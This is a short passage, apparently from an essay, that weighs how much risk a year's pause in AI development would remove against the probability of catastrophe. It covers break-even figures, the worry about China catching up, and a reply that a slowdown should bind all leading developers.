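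People argue least about *r*, which matters just as much as *p* and which neither side has measured. If a year's delay removed only 0.5% of the risk, the break-even probability would rise to 25%. If only American laboratories stopped and less careful developers elsewhere caught up, *r* could be zero or negative, and then no probability of doom, however high, would justify the delay. Reddy's fear of falling behind China is most relevant here, and a person can share it while agreeing with Yudkowsky about the danger. Those who want a slowdown reply that it should bind every leading developer, including China's, and that the time should go into safety research.
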